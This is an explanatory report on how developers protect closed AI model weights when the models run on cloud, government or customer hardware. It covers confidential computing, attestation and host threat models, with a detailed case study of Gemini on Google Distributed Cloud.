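# Serving Closed Frontier Model Weights from Hardware the Developer Does Not Control

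## What it means to run a closed model on someone else's machines

A large AI model consists, for practical purposes, of a program and a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and what the model can do depends almost entirely on them. The program that combines them with a user's input is short by comparison. The company that trained the model (the developer) can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them secret and sell only the model's answers. Models whose weights the developer keeps secret, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are called closed models.

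Developers run closed models in their own buildings, but also at partner clouds and specialist hosting firms, on government networks and in customers' own data centres. Whoever owns, houses or operates the machine is the host. The host can log in as the machine's administrator and can physically open it, which puts the secret weights at risk. Techniques known as confidential computing help protect the weights from the host, and how much they achieve depends on which of the host's powers the developer is worried about.

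### Why a copy matters, and why developers ship one anyway

The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model without the developer, so there is no account to close, no bill to pay and nobody to enforce the rules of use. Someone who steals a copy also gets the result of the training without paying for it.

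For some models, dangerous capabilities are a bigger worry than money. Pattern Labs and Anthropic draw on a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of protection. RAND recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities. These levels should hold against attackers up to the most capable states.

A developer also cannot revoke a stolen copy of the weights, because they work on any suitable machine without its permission. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and every further copy works as well as the first. Even an encrypted copy has some value, because a thief can store it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

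Developers send the weights out anyway mostly because customers want them to. A hospital or a bank may have to keep its records in a particular country or building, a requirement known as data residency. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* lists this together with legal compliance and latency, the delay between question and answer, which shrinks when the model runs close to its users. Some customers do not want the developer to see what they type. Others send so many requests that they would rather run the model on their own hardware than pay per use, a motive NVIDIA gives some prominence. NVIDIA makes the graphics processors (GPUs) on which many of these models run, so it has an interest in promoting such deployments, but the commercial case for them is clear. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that companies that must keep AI on their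 own premises often have to build their own models or use open ones. A developer of closed models that refuses to ship its weights loses those sales. Google offers Gemini on customers' premises.

Clouds differ slightly because the host itself may sell access to the model, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service, and the developer can reach the cloud's existing customers.

### Five parties and what they keep from one another

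Running a closed model on someone else's machines involves the developer, the host and the customer who sends in questions and documents. Confidential computing adds the chip maker, which builds the processors whose protections everyone relies on, and the key holder, which runs the service that releases the key for decrypting the weights. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* assigns the key holder's job to the developer or an organisation the developer appoints.

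| Party | What it wants to protect | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, model design, serving code | Host and customer |
| Host | Its machines and its other tenants | Hostile code inside the developer's or customer's workload |
| Customer | Questions, documents, answers | Developer, and the host if that is another firm |
| Key holder | Decryption keys and the list of approved software | Anyone whose machine has not passed the check |
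| Chip maker | The signing keys behind its chips, and its own designs | Everyone else |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. When a company runs a closed model in its own data centre, it is both customer and host, and the people with the most use for the model also have the machine in their building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a cloud host, by contrast, wants to be able to assure the other parties that it *cannot* read their secrets.

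The chip maker's place in the table deserves some suspicion. Although vendors describe the technique as removing the need for trust, it removes only the need to trust the operating system's developers, the host's administrators and the makers of peripheral devices. The chip maker and the key holder must still be trusted. If the signing keys behind the chips leak, an attacker can forge the proof that the whole arrangement depends on. Outsiders also have few ways to check the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's GPU protections work from patents, drivers and intercepted messages, because NVIDIA has left many details undocumented and much of the software closed.

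### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit across a network, but not while it is in use, because a processor needs the decrypted values to compute with them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and confidential computing tries to confine them to a small part of the machine and prevent the host from accessing it.

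*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment must provide some assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter its data, or alter its code.

On the main processor (CPU), the usual form is the confidential virtual machine (CVM). A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, and the sharing is managed by a program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, but Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this. According to Gu and colleagues, each CVM gets its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses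 to encrypt and decrypt everything that passes between the processor and the CVM's private memory. Software inside the CVM reads and writes as usual, but the memory chips hold only ciphertext, and the hypervisor never has the key. Further checks stop the host from tampering with the memory or rearranging it.

A CVM is enough for a program that runs only on the CPU, such as payroll software, but a large model runs mainly on GPUs. These are separate devices with their own memory, and by default a CVM lets no device access its private memory. NVIDIA therefore built a confidential mode into its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation and continuing with Blackwell. This mode works only together with a CVM on the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU's driver, running inside the CVM, and the GPU's firmware exchange keys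 to establish a shared secret that the host does not have. They then encrypt what they send each other across the PCIe link, which connects the CPU and GPU. Each message also carries a tag that exposes tampering, and a running counter makes replayed messages fail. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's debugging port and the performance counters from which an observer might infer what the GPU is computing.

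None of this slows the model much when the operator sets it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with and without protection. They found that protection reduced speed by about 1 to 3 percent when configured well and 30 to 40 percent when configured badly. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection works.

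Attestation lets the developer tell a protected machine from an imitation remotely. As the machine starts, the hardware computes fingerprints, called measurements, of the firmware and software it loads, and signs a report of them with a key that traces back to the chip maker. On NVIDIA's GPUs, that key comes from a unique identity burned into the chip during manufacture. The CPU and the GPU each produce a report. A remote party checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements it approved in advance. The key holder sends the decryption key, a step called key release, only if everything matches.

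Confidential computing requires attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not apply the term to a CVM that nobody attests, because nothing then prevents secrets from being released to a machine that has the wrong software or its protection switched off. The guide also notes that the measurements mostly describe the machine as it was at launch, so they do not reveal an attacker who breaks into the running software afterwards.

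### The path of the weights

Suppose a developer ships a one-terabyte model to a host with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Each GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model fits on one server with memory left over.

1. *At the developer.* The weights come out of training in readable form, unless the developer also trained the model inside a protected environment. The developer encrypts them and lodges the key with the key holder.
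2. *On the host's disk.* The file is ciphertext. The host can copy it or delete it but cannot read it.
3. *Into the CVM.* The CVM starts, fetches the ciphertext, sends its attestation reports to the key holder and receives the key in its private memory. The weights are still unreadable.
4. *In the CVM's memory.* The CVM decrypts the weights. **Readable here** to any software inside the CVM. On the memory chips themselves they are ciphertext again, under the CVM's own key.
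5. *Across to the GPU.* The CVM encrypts the weights once more, under the key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a staging area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. The host can look into this buffer and finds ciphertext. The GPU collects the data over the PCIe link.
6. *In the GPU.* The GPU decrypts the weights and places them in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits inside the same package as the processor. **Readable here** for as long as the model runs.

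Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted path from CPU to GPU. At that rate, each GPU would load its eighth of the model in roughly 13 seconds, if all eight can load at once without slowing one another. The weights may then stay in HBM for weeks.

Sources disagree on whether the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Asad and Grunseid write that they stay encrypted there. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory at runtime, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise describe unencrypted data in the accelerator's private memory. The second account is more credible because Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given, although Gu and colleagues studied the older H100, not Blackwell. If the second account is right, the weights in HBM are protected by access control inside the GPU and the difficulty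 of getting a probe into the package, rather than by encryption.

The hardware generation also matters for traffic between GPUs. A model spread over eight GPUs constantly passes intermediate results between them over a link called NVLink. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell encrypts this traffic but Hopper does not.

### Three powers of a host

The word "host" covers largely unrelated abilities, and much of the confusion about confidential computing comes from treating them as one.

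The host's staff control the operating system, the hypervisor, the storage and the remote-management tools. Engineers designed confidential computing mainly to guard against this power. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says only that nobody with privileged access to the infrastructure should see weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, accepts that the technique shields data from direct inspection by an administrator, but considers it not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, which then need patches. An attacker could also get in through a weakness in the model-serving program inside the CVM, which memory encryption would not prevent. The protection against administrators therefore seems strong but incomplete.

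A host can also switch the machine off, cut its network connection or refuse to start the model, and confidential computing is not designed to prevent this. A machine without power reveals nothing to an administrator, but a host that controls the network can block the developer's messages, including one that withdraws permission to run the model. Any scheme that relies on such messages must therefore make the machine stop running the model when they stop arriving.

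A host can also open the machine, and official accounts differ on which physical attacks confidential computing should protect against. The Confidential Computing Consortium said it should address basic ones, such as listening in on a memory bus, and excluded only long or invasive ones, such as work on the chip with an electron microscope. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against memory-bus taps among NVIDIA's goals, but NVIDIA's threat model for deploying closed models excludes all physical attacks. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* supports the more cautious position, describing a 2025 attack that used a $1,000 device on the memory bus to obtain attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems.

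The consortium's stated aim is only to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", and it concedes that states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. That standard is sensible for most business data, but the weights of a leading model are worth far more to a thief, who could therefore justify a more expensive attack.

In practice, the data centre's locks and guards fill the gap, and the consortium's 2026 guide says confidential computing depends on them. This works tolerably if the machine is in a well-run cloud facility. But *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that an attestation report contains no information about who operates the machine. A genuine chip running approved software can produce a valid report in a guarded data centre or in a thief's workshop, and the developer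 has to find out by other means which it is.

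## Choosing where the weights may go

Before it ships anything, the developer has to decide whose site will house the hardware. It can send the weights to a large partner cloud, a specialist hosting firm, a competitor with data centres, a government network, or the customer's own premises. It can choose differently for each model.

The table compares four cases: Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service; servers that a developer rents from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company; OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States; and models from SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on Dell servers. Hosts and developers publish little about who has custody of the weights, so the entries on physical access are inferred from who runs the building.

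| | Partner cloud (Claude on Bedrock) | Specialist host (CoreWeave) | Government network (o3 on Venado) | Customer's premises (SpaceXAI on Dell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware? | Amazon | CoreWeave | US government | Customer |
| Who operates it? | Amazon | CoreWeave the hardware, the developer its own software | Los Alamos | Customer |
| Who can touch it? | Amazon's data-centre staff | CoreWeave's staff and the building's | Laboratory staff | Customer's staff and repair engineers |
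| Who holds the keys? | Probably Amazon | Developer, for stored data | Unclear | Developer or its appointee, in NVIDIA's design |
| Can the developer log in? | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Confidential computing for the weights? | Assumed at most | Planned | Assumed at most | Documented |

### Partner clouds

According to *Data protection*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), each company that supplies models to AWS's Bedrock service has one "Model Deployment Account" in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. After the supplier delivers its model, AWS copies the supplier's software into the account. From then on, the supplier has no access to the account, its logs, or the customers' prompts and answers.

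Anthropic can't log in to the deployment accounts that serve Claude through Bedrock. This protects customers from Anthropic, but it does little to protect the weights from AWS, which administers the accounts and permissions involved. AWS does not mention using confidential computing for the weights. Unless it uses protections it has not described, some of its staff or software must be able to reach a readable copy.

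A developer locked out of the account can sometimes still see what customers send and receive. AWS's *Data retention* lists a setting that lets Bedrock keep customers' inputs and outputs and share them with the model's supplier, and customers must accept it to use certain models. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* objected that a single account-wide change let Anthropic hold prompts and outputs for 30 days. The version of *Data retention* in AWS's European documentation marks this setting as legacy and describes another, under which AWS staff review the content and the supplier never receives it. Some suppliers require that review. A developer whose model is served this way relies on its host to look for misuse as well as to guard the weights.

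*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack writer elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic had partnerships with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure by November 2025. Microsoft offers Claude through Foundry, its model catalogue, and sells OpenAI's models through Azure. It is harder to tell where the weights are for these other large clouds than for AWS, because a catalogue entry does not show their location. The cloud may hold its own copy, as AWS does, or it may forward each request to servers the developer runs, in which case the weights stay on those servers.

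Some evidence about Azure comes from the customer's side. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes isolated Microsoft environments that run models on private servers and send no data to outside AI companies. These environments would keep a developer out much as Bedrock does, but the article doesn't cover what Microsoft's administrators can read. Where AWS serves OpenAI's models from a deployment account, they would come under the same rules as Claude.

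Azure and Google Cloud both rent out GPUs with confidential computing, which could protect a developer's weights. But it is still only an assumption that confidential computing protects the weights of Claude on Google Cloud and Foundry, or of OpenAI's models on Azure and AWS.

### Specialist hosts and competitors

A developer that rents whole servers keeps much more control. It logs in, installs its own software and holds its own keys, while the host supplies power, cooling and repairs. Such a server is called bare metal because no hypervisor runs between the developer's software and the hardware.

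On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched a confidential mode for bare-metal servers, aimed at developers of leading models who want to use other companies' data centres. According to NVIDIA, the developer operates and verifies the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider is outside the trusted boundary. The Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing in some form.

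Cohere, a Canadian developer, may be an early adopter of the bare-metal mode. It plans to build the mode into Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate copy of the model. Model Vault already uses confidential computing. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports the company's claim that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can check it for leaks. This gives customers a reason to believe the claim and need not reveal the weights.

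A host that rents out bare metal still keeps some control over the machine. Lambda, another specialist host, gives tenants direct access to the processor, memory and GPU, and to a security chip that attests to what the machine loaded at startup. But Lambda keeps the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server, and uses it to monitor the hardware and control how the machine starts. An attacker who took over that controller could interfere with startup, so the developer needs attestation even on a machine that it administers itself.

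CoreWeave announced a security framework on the same day as NVIDIA's launch. It lets tenants encrypt stored data with keys from their own systems, and CoreWeave's staff can access a server only when the tenant authorises it for a particular job. These protections are useful, but neither hides the weights while the model is running. To do that, CoreWeave intends to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing to its servers, beginning with some bare-metal machines. It named Rubin servers for this and expected them in the last quarter of 2026. CoreWeave says the framework "replaces assurances with architecture", but at the time of the announcement it had only promised protection for weights in use.

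CoreWeave also advertises that it doesn't develop competing models. Not all the large clouds can claim this, since Google hosts Claude and also sells Gemini. A competitor would know how to use stolen weights, and it could learn from them without offering the stolen model to anyone.

Companies do place sensitive AI services with competitors, and Apple has obtained far more public detail from Google than AWS gives about Claude. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests on servers, to Google Cloud. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists the protections: Intel's TDX on the CPU, NVIDIA's confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip, and open-source host software that Apple and Google engineered together. Lugani and Narjala are Google employees describing a Google product. Apple's purpose is to protect its users'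 data, but the same barriers should also keep Google's administrators away from the model. A developer with enough bargaining power could presumably ask for something similar.

### Government networks

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put a model on Venado. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another of its reasoning models there. Los Alamos then moved the machine to a classified network, and on 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3. The laboratory had said earlier that researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share the machine.

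The laboratory has the model on its own supercomputer, whereas a cloud customer sends questions to OpenAI. A classified site probably keeps ordinary thieves out better than most commercial hosts, since the staff are vetted and the network is closed. It also makes it difficult for the developer to supervise remotely. If the government decided to copy the weights, OpenAI might have no technical way to stop it.

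Confidential computing would help here, but Venado probably lacked it. The machine uses NVIDIA's GH200 chips, which join a Hopper GPU to NVIDIA's Grace CPU. Hopper's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine, which usually relies on Intel or AMD technology. NVIDIA extended support to Grace Blackwell rack systems, the next generation of this pairing, only in October 2026. In 2025, OpenAI therefore most likely relied on physical security, access rules and its trust in the laboratory to protect the weights.

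### The customer's own premises

Confidential computing is most clearly useful when the customer owns the machine. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' Dell servers, with confidential computing protecting both the weights and the customer's data. On its current product page, NVIDIA describes the arrangement as already in use on Blackwell GPUs but names no customer. Dell also describes protection for proprietary weights "in use", which it provides with the security company Fortanix. Deepgram, which makes speech models, uses technology from Fortanix and NVIDIA to protect its weights on customers' premises, and Google offers Gemini on Dell servers in a similar way.

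Of the hosting arrangements, this one has the best-documented protection against administrators, but it also gives the host the most freedom to tamper with the hardware. NVIDIA's design withholds the key until the machine passes attestation. However, its threat model excludes physical attacks, and the customer can open the machine at any time, in a room the developer may never visit.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI has agreed to make its leading models available on premises through Dell. ServeTheHome listed it among the companies that had announced this. According to NVIDIA's account of the same event, OpenAI's coding tool Codex will connect to Dell's data platform, and the two companies will "explore" further links. Connecting a tool to a customer's files doesn't require shipping any weights. NVIDIA's account seems safer to believe because it is more specific.

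### Which chips can protect the weights

The developer also has to check the accelerators, the processors that do most of the model's arithmetic, because a host may offer confidential computing on one kind and not on another.

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Its newest systems extend the protection from single servers to whole racks. The Vera Rubin NVL72 protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as a single area. Developers need rack-scale protection for models too large for an eight-GPU server.

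Google's accelerators, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing in October 2025. Two blog posts had suggested that the seventh generation did, but when elsiejang1 asked at a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop, a Google representative confirmed that it did not and said that more demand might lead the company to plan for it. The seventh-generation chip does check its own software at startup, but elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption on it.

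TPUs probably still lack confidential computing, judging by Google's later announcements. All the confidential accelerators that Lugani and Narjala listed in June 2026 were NVIDIA GPUs. In October, RTTNews' *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) reported that Google planned to offer confidential computing across whole racks, again using NVIDIA's technology. The lack of TPU support is a little surprising, because Google DeepMind's safety framework of May 2024 had already listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest security level.

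Amazon's own accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia, are in a similar position. AWS can verify that a machine is running approved software before it decrypts any weights, and its Nitro system isolates tenants from one another. But elsiejang1 found in early 2026 that AWS's protected areas had historically covered only the CPU, and that there was no documented memory encryption on the accelerators comparable to NVIDIA's confidential mode. AWS may have added such encryption since, but a developer should ask for evidence before relying on it.

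AMD's Instinct GPUs fall in between. A confidential virtual machine can exchange data with them over an encrypted link, but the GPU has no protected area of its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat designs that rely on the CPU in this way as a fallback, and they concede that the approach isn't completely secure.

This matters a lot for Anthropic, which runs Claude on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Some copies of Claude probably run on chips that lack this protection altogether. Anthropic could keep its most sensitive models on NVIDIA's hardware, but elsiejang1 points out that this gets harder as the number of chip types grows.

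Even NVIDIA's hardware doesn't satisfy RAND's standard for models with dangerous capabilities. RAND's fourth security level calls for a protected environment that resists physical attacks, runs only audited and signed code, and generates the weights' encryption key itself and never releases it. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not meet the requirement for physical resistance. Key release also appears to miss the requirement for generating the key, since the key comes from outside the machine.

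### Limiting the damage in advance

None of the four hosts can rule out theft, so the developer should also consider how much harm a theft would do. The simplest precaution is to send a less valuable model. The Gemini model that Google and Dell are bringing to customers' premises is Gemini 3 Flash, according to Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era*. Flash is Google's smaller, cheaper line, so a thief would gain less from it than from Google's strongest model.

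An older model offers similar protection, since its commercial value falls as newer ones overtake it. Age does less to prevent misuse, because a model that can give someone serious help with a weapon can still do so after its developer releases a better one. However, customers may not want a weaker model, particularly if they can run a good open one instead.

The developer can also use fewer sites. AWS creates a separate deployment account for each supplier in each region, so adding a region can mean adding a copy. Suppose that each of *n* sites has the same independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

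1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each of ten sites has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 9.6 percent. If one of the ten is a weak site with a 10 percent chance, the overall chance rises to 17.8 percent. Dropping the weak site lowers it to 8.6 percent, while dropping one of the good sites lowers it only to 17.0 percent. These numbers are invented, but it seems reasonable to remove the worst site first and then ask whether all the others are needed. Real sites are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because a flaw in one chip design can expose every site that uses it.

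Finally, the developer can prefer hosts that would lose more if they were caught stealing the weights. CoreWeave claims nine of the ten leading AI model developers as customers, and if it were proven to have stolen from one, it could lose most of the others. A company that has bought a single server risks much less. A competitor may also risk a great deal, but stealing the weights would benefit it more than it would other hosts.

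Concern for its reputation restrains the host as a company, but does less to restrain an employee who has been bribed or is acting under a government's orders. elsiejang1 raises this worry about American plans to export complete AI systems to data centres in allied countries, where the local staff may answer to someone other than the cloud company. The restraint also depends on the theft being discovered and traced to the host. If several hosts hold identical copies and a copy turns up elsewhere, the developer may be unable to tell which host lost it.

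## A deployed example: Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud services that runs in the customer's building. Customers have been able to run Gemini on it since 2025. Google publishes the server's parts list, the firewall rules and some of the contract terms, so outsiders can check far more about this deployment than about Claude on Bedrock or o3 on Venado.

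Google sells Gemini on this platform in two main versions. The air-gapped version runs at a site with no outside network connection, while the connected version keeps a permanent link to Google. Nearly everything Google has published about protecting the weights concerns the connected version, but the air-gapped version went on general sale first and goes to the customers Google can supervise least.

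### From announcement to general sale

On 9 April 2025, Google announced its plan to offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025), the Google vice-president in charge of the platform, promised Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, and a public preview in the third quarter. Shirodkar added that the platform's air-gapped version was now authorised for the US government's Secret and Top Secret work. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) identified the server as the PowerEdge XE9780, also with Blackwell GPUs. Dell would install the hardware, Google would install the software, and the customer would pay a flat licence fee per server.

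SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported on 27 August that the air-gapped version was generally available, while the connected one was in preview. The models offered were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they ran on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Early customers included three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

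Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) date the connected preview to 3 September and warn that model deployments might fail intermittently. The notes had no later entry as of June 2026, so the connected version was probably still in preview.

Google announced newer hardware on 22 April 2026. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, wrote that connected customers could now try "the latest Gemini Flash models" on Blackwell and its successor, Blackwell Ultra, which air-gapped customers could already use. The same day, Cirrascale, a hosting firm in San Diego, said it would also offer Gemini on Google's platform. In July, Google offered the platform to companies and public bodies in India, according to *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

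By 30 October 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and servers with Blackwell Ultra GPUs were generally available on the air-gapped version. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports a preview of a search tool that lets analysts ask questions about documents, audio and video stored on the site. In November, Google said it would also bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a platform that local partners run.

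| | Air-gapped | Connected | Cirrascale's server | Google Cloud Dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the hardware? | Google | Customer, from Google's parts list | Cirrascale or the customer | Unclear |
| Who runs it? | Google, where it serves Gemini | Google the software, customer the hardware | Cirrascale, with Google's software | Local partner |
| Link to Google | None | Constant | Either, according to Cirrascale | Can run 12 months without one |
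| Model named | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash in the documentation, newer Flash models in preview | "Gemini", with no version | "Gemini", with no version |
| Published account of attestation | None for Gemini | Intel-based, with a heartbeat | None | None |
| Latest known status | Generally available | Preview | Preview (April 2026) | Planned |

The word "appliance" refers to two different products here. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists rugged, portable appliances among the forms of its air-gapped product, alongside full data-centre racks. Google Cloud describes that appliance as a cluster of three servers. Cirrascale uses the word for a single Dell server with eight GPUs.

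### Installing the connected version

A customer who wants the connected version must first buy a Dell XE9680 with two Intel Xeon processors, eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. Each deployment consists of one such machine, and Google's software does not run on any other configuration. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists part numbers even for the drives and power cords. The machine weighs 113 kilograms and can draw 11 kilowatts.

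This strictness probably helps security as well as support, because Google's list of reference values for attestation is much easier to maintain if every customer has the same processors and firmware. Before installation, the customer runs a validation program that records the hardware and sends the result to Google, along with the machine's serial identifiers. A Google technician then visits and installs the software.

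Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* assigns the customer responsibility for buying and maintaining the hardware, while Google deploys and manages the software, including Gemini and the cluster software around the confidential virtual machines. The customer therefore has less administrative power than an ordinary host. Confidential computing is a second barrier in case the customer gets around Google's management of the machine.

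The customer could try to interfere with startup. It can open the machine, and at least during setup it has the password to the baseboard management controller, because the validation program prompts for it. Lambda doesn't give customers access to this controller when it rents out servers, but Google has to rely on attestation to detect interference.

The weights arrive over the internet. Google's firewall rules include model downloads in the traffic that the customer must allow, and Google requires a connection of at least 1 gigabit per second. At 1 gigabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take roughly two and a quarter hours to download.

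### Attestation and the 30-minute heartbeat

Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, which Google checks remotely for as long as they run. The checks rely on Intel technology, which Google's pages call TDX in one place and, in another, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older system for protecting single programs. The two names are compatible because TDX relies on parts of SGX to sign its reports and both use the same Intel certificate service.

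That service supplies the certificates that show whether a signature came from a genuine Intel processor. The customer has to open the account with Intel and give Google the access key, even though the customer is the party Google is guarding against. This doesn't obviously weaken the check, because Intel signs the certificates and access to them doesn't let the customer forge one. If the customer closes the account, its own copy of Gemini will most likely stop working.

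Attestation continues after startup as a heartbeat, a check that the machine and Google repeat over a live connection. If the heartbeat fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it resumes. Presumably Google can stop the heartbeat itself, which would let it shut down the model if a customer breaks the contract. The customer also depends on its internet connection, since an outage of more than 30 minutes stops the model even though it runs on the customer's premises.

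Google's description covers only the Intel side, but SiliconANGLE reported that the platform supports confidential computing on GPUs as well as CPUs. Google probably checks both, because the weights are in the GPUs most of the time and checking only the CPU would leave them exposed. But it hasn't said so publicly, and it hasn't published the reference values, which a customer or an auditor would need in order to see what software Google approves.

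The firewall rules allow connections to a "recitation check service" at Google, which, judging by its name, looks for answers that repeat existing text word for word. Google promises that customers can keep all their data on their premises and within their local network. It may have designed the check so that nothing sensitive leaves the customer's premises, but a bank or hospital should still ask what the service receives before relying on that promise.

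### Blackwell in the announcements, H200 in the documentation

The H200 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. In every announcement from April 2025 on, the hardware for customers' own servers was Blackwell, but in August 2026 Google's parts list still required eight H200s in the older Dell chassis. The only model in the documentation was Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Google had been previewing newer Flash models for connected customers since April. Customers in the Blackwell preview may get separate instructions, or the public documentation may be out of date. Either way, a security reviewer shouldn't assume that a given site has the announced hardware.

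The difference affects the weights' protection because the H200s, unlike Blackwell GPUs, don't encrypt the data they send each other. Intermediate results, though not the weights themselves, therefore travel between the GPUs in readable form. The customer has the server, but would have to physically attack the links inside it to read them.

NVIDIA claims that on Blackwell the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data (used for extra training that adapts a model to the customer's needs) stay hidden even from the infrastructure's operators. This is mainly a promise to customers, and it doesn't mention Gemini's weights. On a customer's own premises, the operator is often the customer, who has no need to hide its prompts from itself, so it is Google that needs protection from the operator.

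### How large a model one server can hold

Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so eight of them have

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The weights have to share this space with the model's working memory. If the working memory takes *W* gigabytes and each parameter takes *b* bytes, the largest model that fits has

*N* = (1,128 − *W*) / *b* billion parameters

If *W* were zero, the limit would be 1,128 billion parameters at one byte each, 564 billion at two bytes each, or 2,256 billion if the developer compressed each parameter to half a byte. Real systems need a good deal of working memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in every conversation it is handling. If working memory took a fifth of the total, about 900 billion parameters would fit at one byte each.

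The listed model's name, "Gemini 2.5 Flash 128k", suggests that it can handle about 128,000 tokens at a time, whereas Shirodkar's announcement advertised contexts of a million. Google doesn't give a reason for the lower limit, but working memory may explain this too, because longer contexts take more memory and a single server has a fixed amount to divide among its users.

Google also doesn't publish Gemini's size, so the calculation gives only an upper bound. It suggests why the smaller Flash line suits this product, since a model with two trillion parameters would fit on this server only with heavy compression. The server could in principle hold some of the weights in its 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, but the model would then run much more slowly.

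Eight of the newer B200s raise the limit by 30 percent, to around 1,464 GB, at about 183 usable gigabytes each. The limit doesn't apply to the air-gapped version, which can fill whole racks, and that may be how Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro there.

### The air-gapped version keeps Google in charge

The air-gapped version can't send a heartbeat to Google, so it needs another safeguard. The main one Google has published is in its *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed on 22 April 2026. The terms let customers or partners operate some of Google's air-gapped software themselves, but generative foundation models, including Gemini, come only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer gets no licence to the models and may not download any part of them, but may send them requests through an application programming interface (API).

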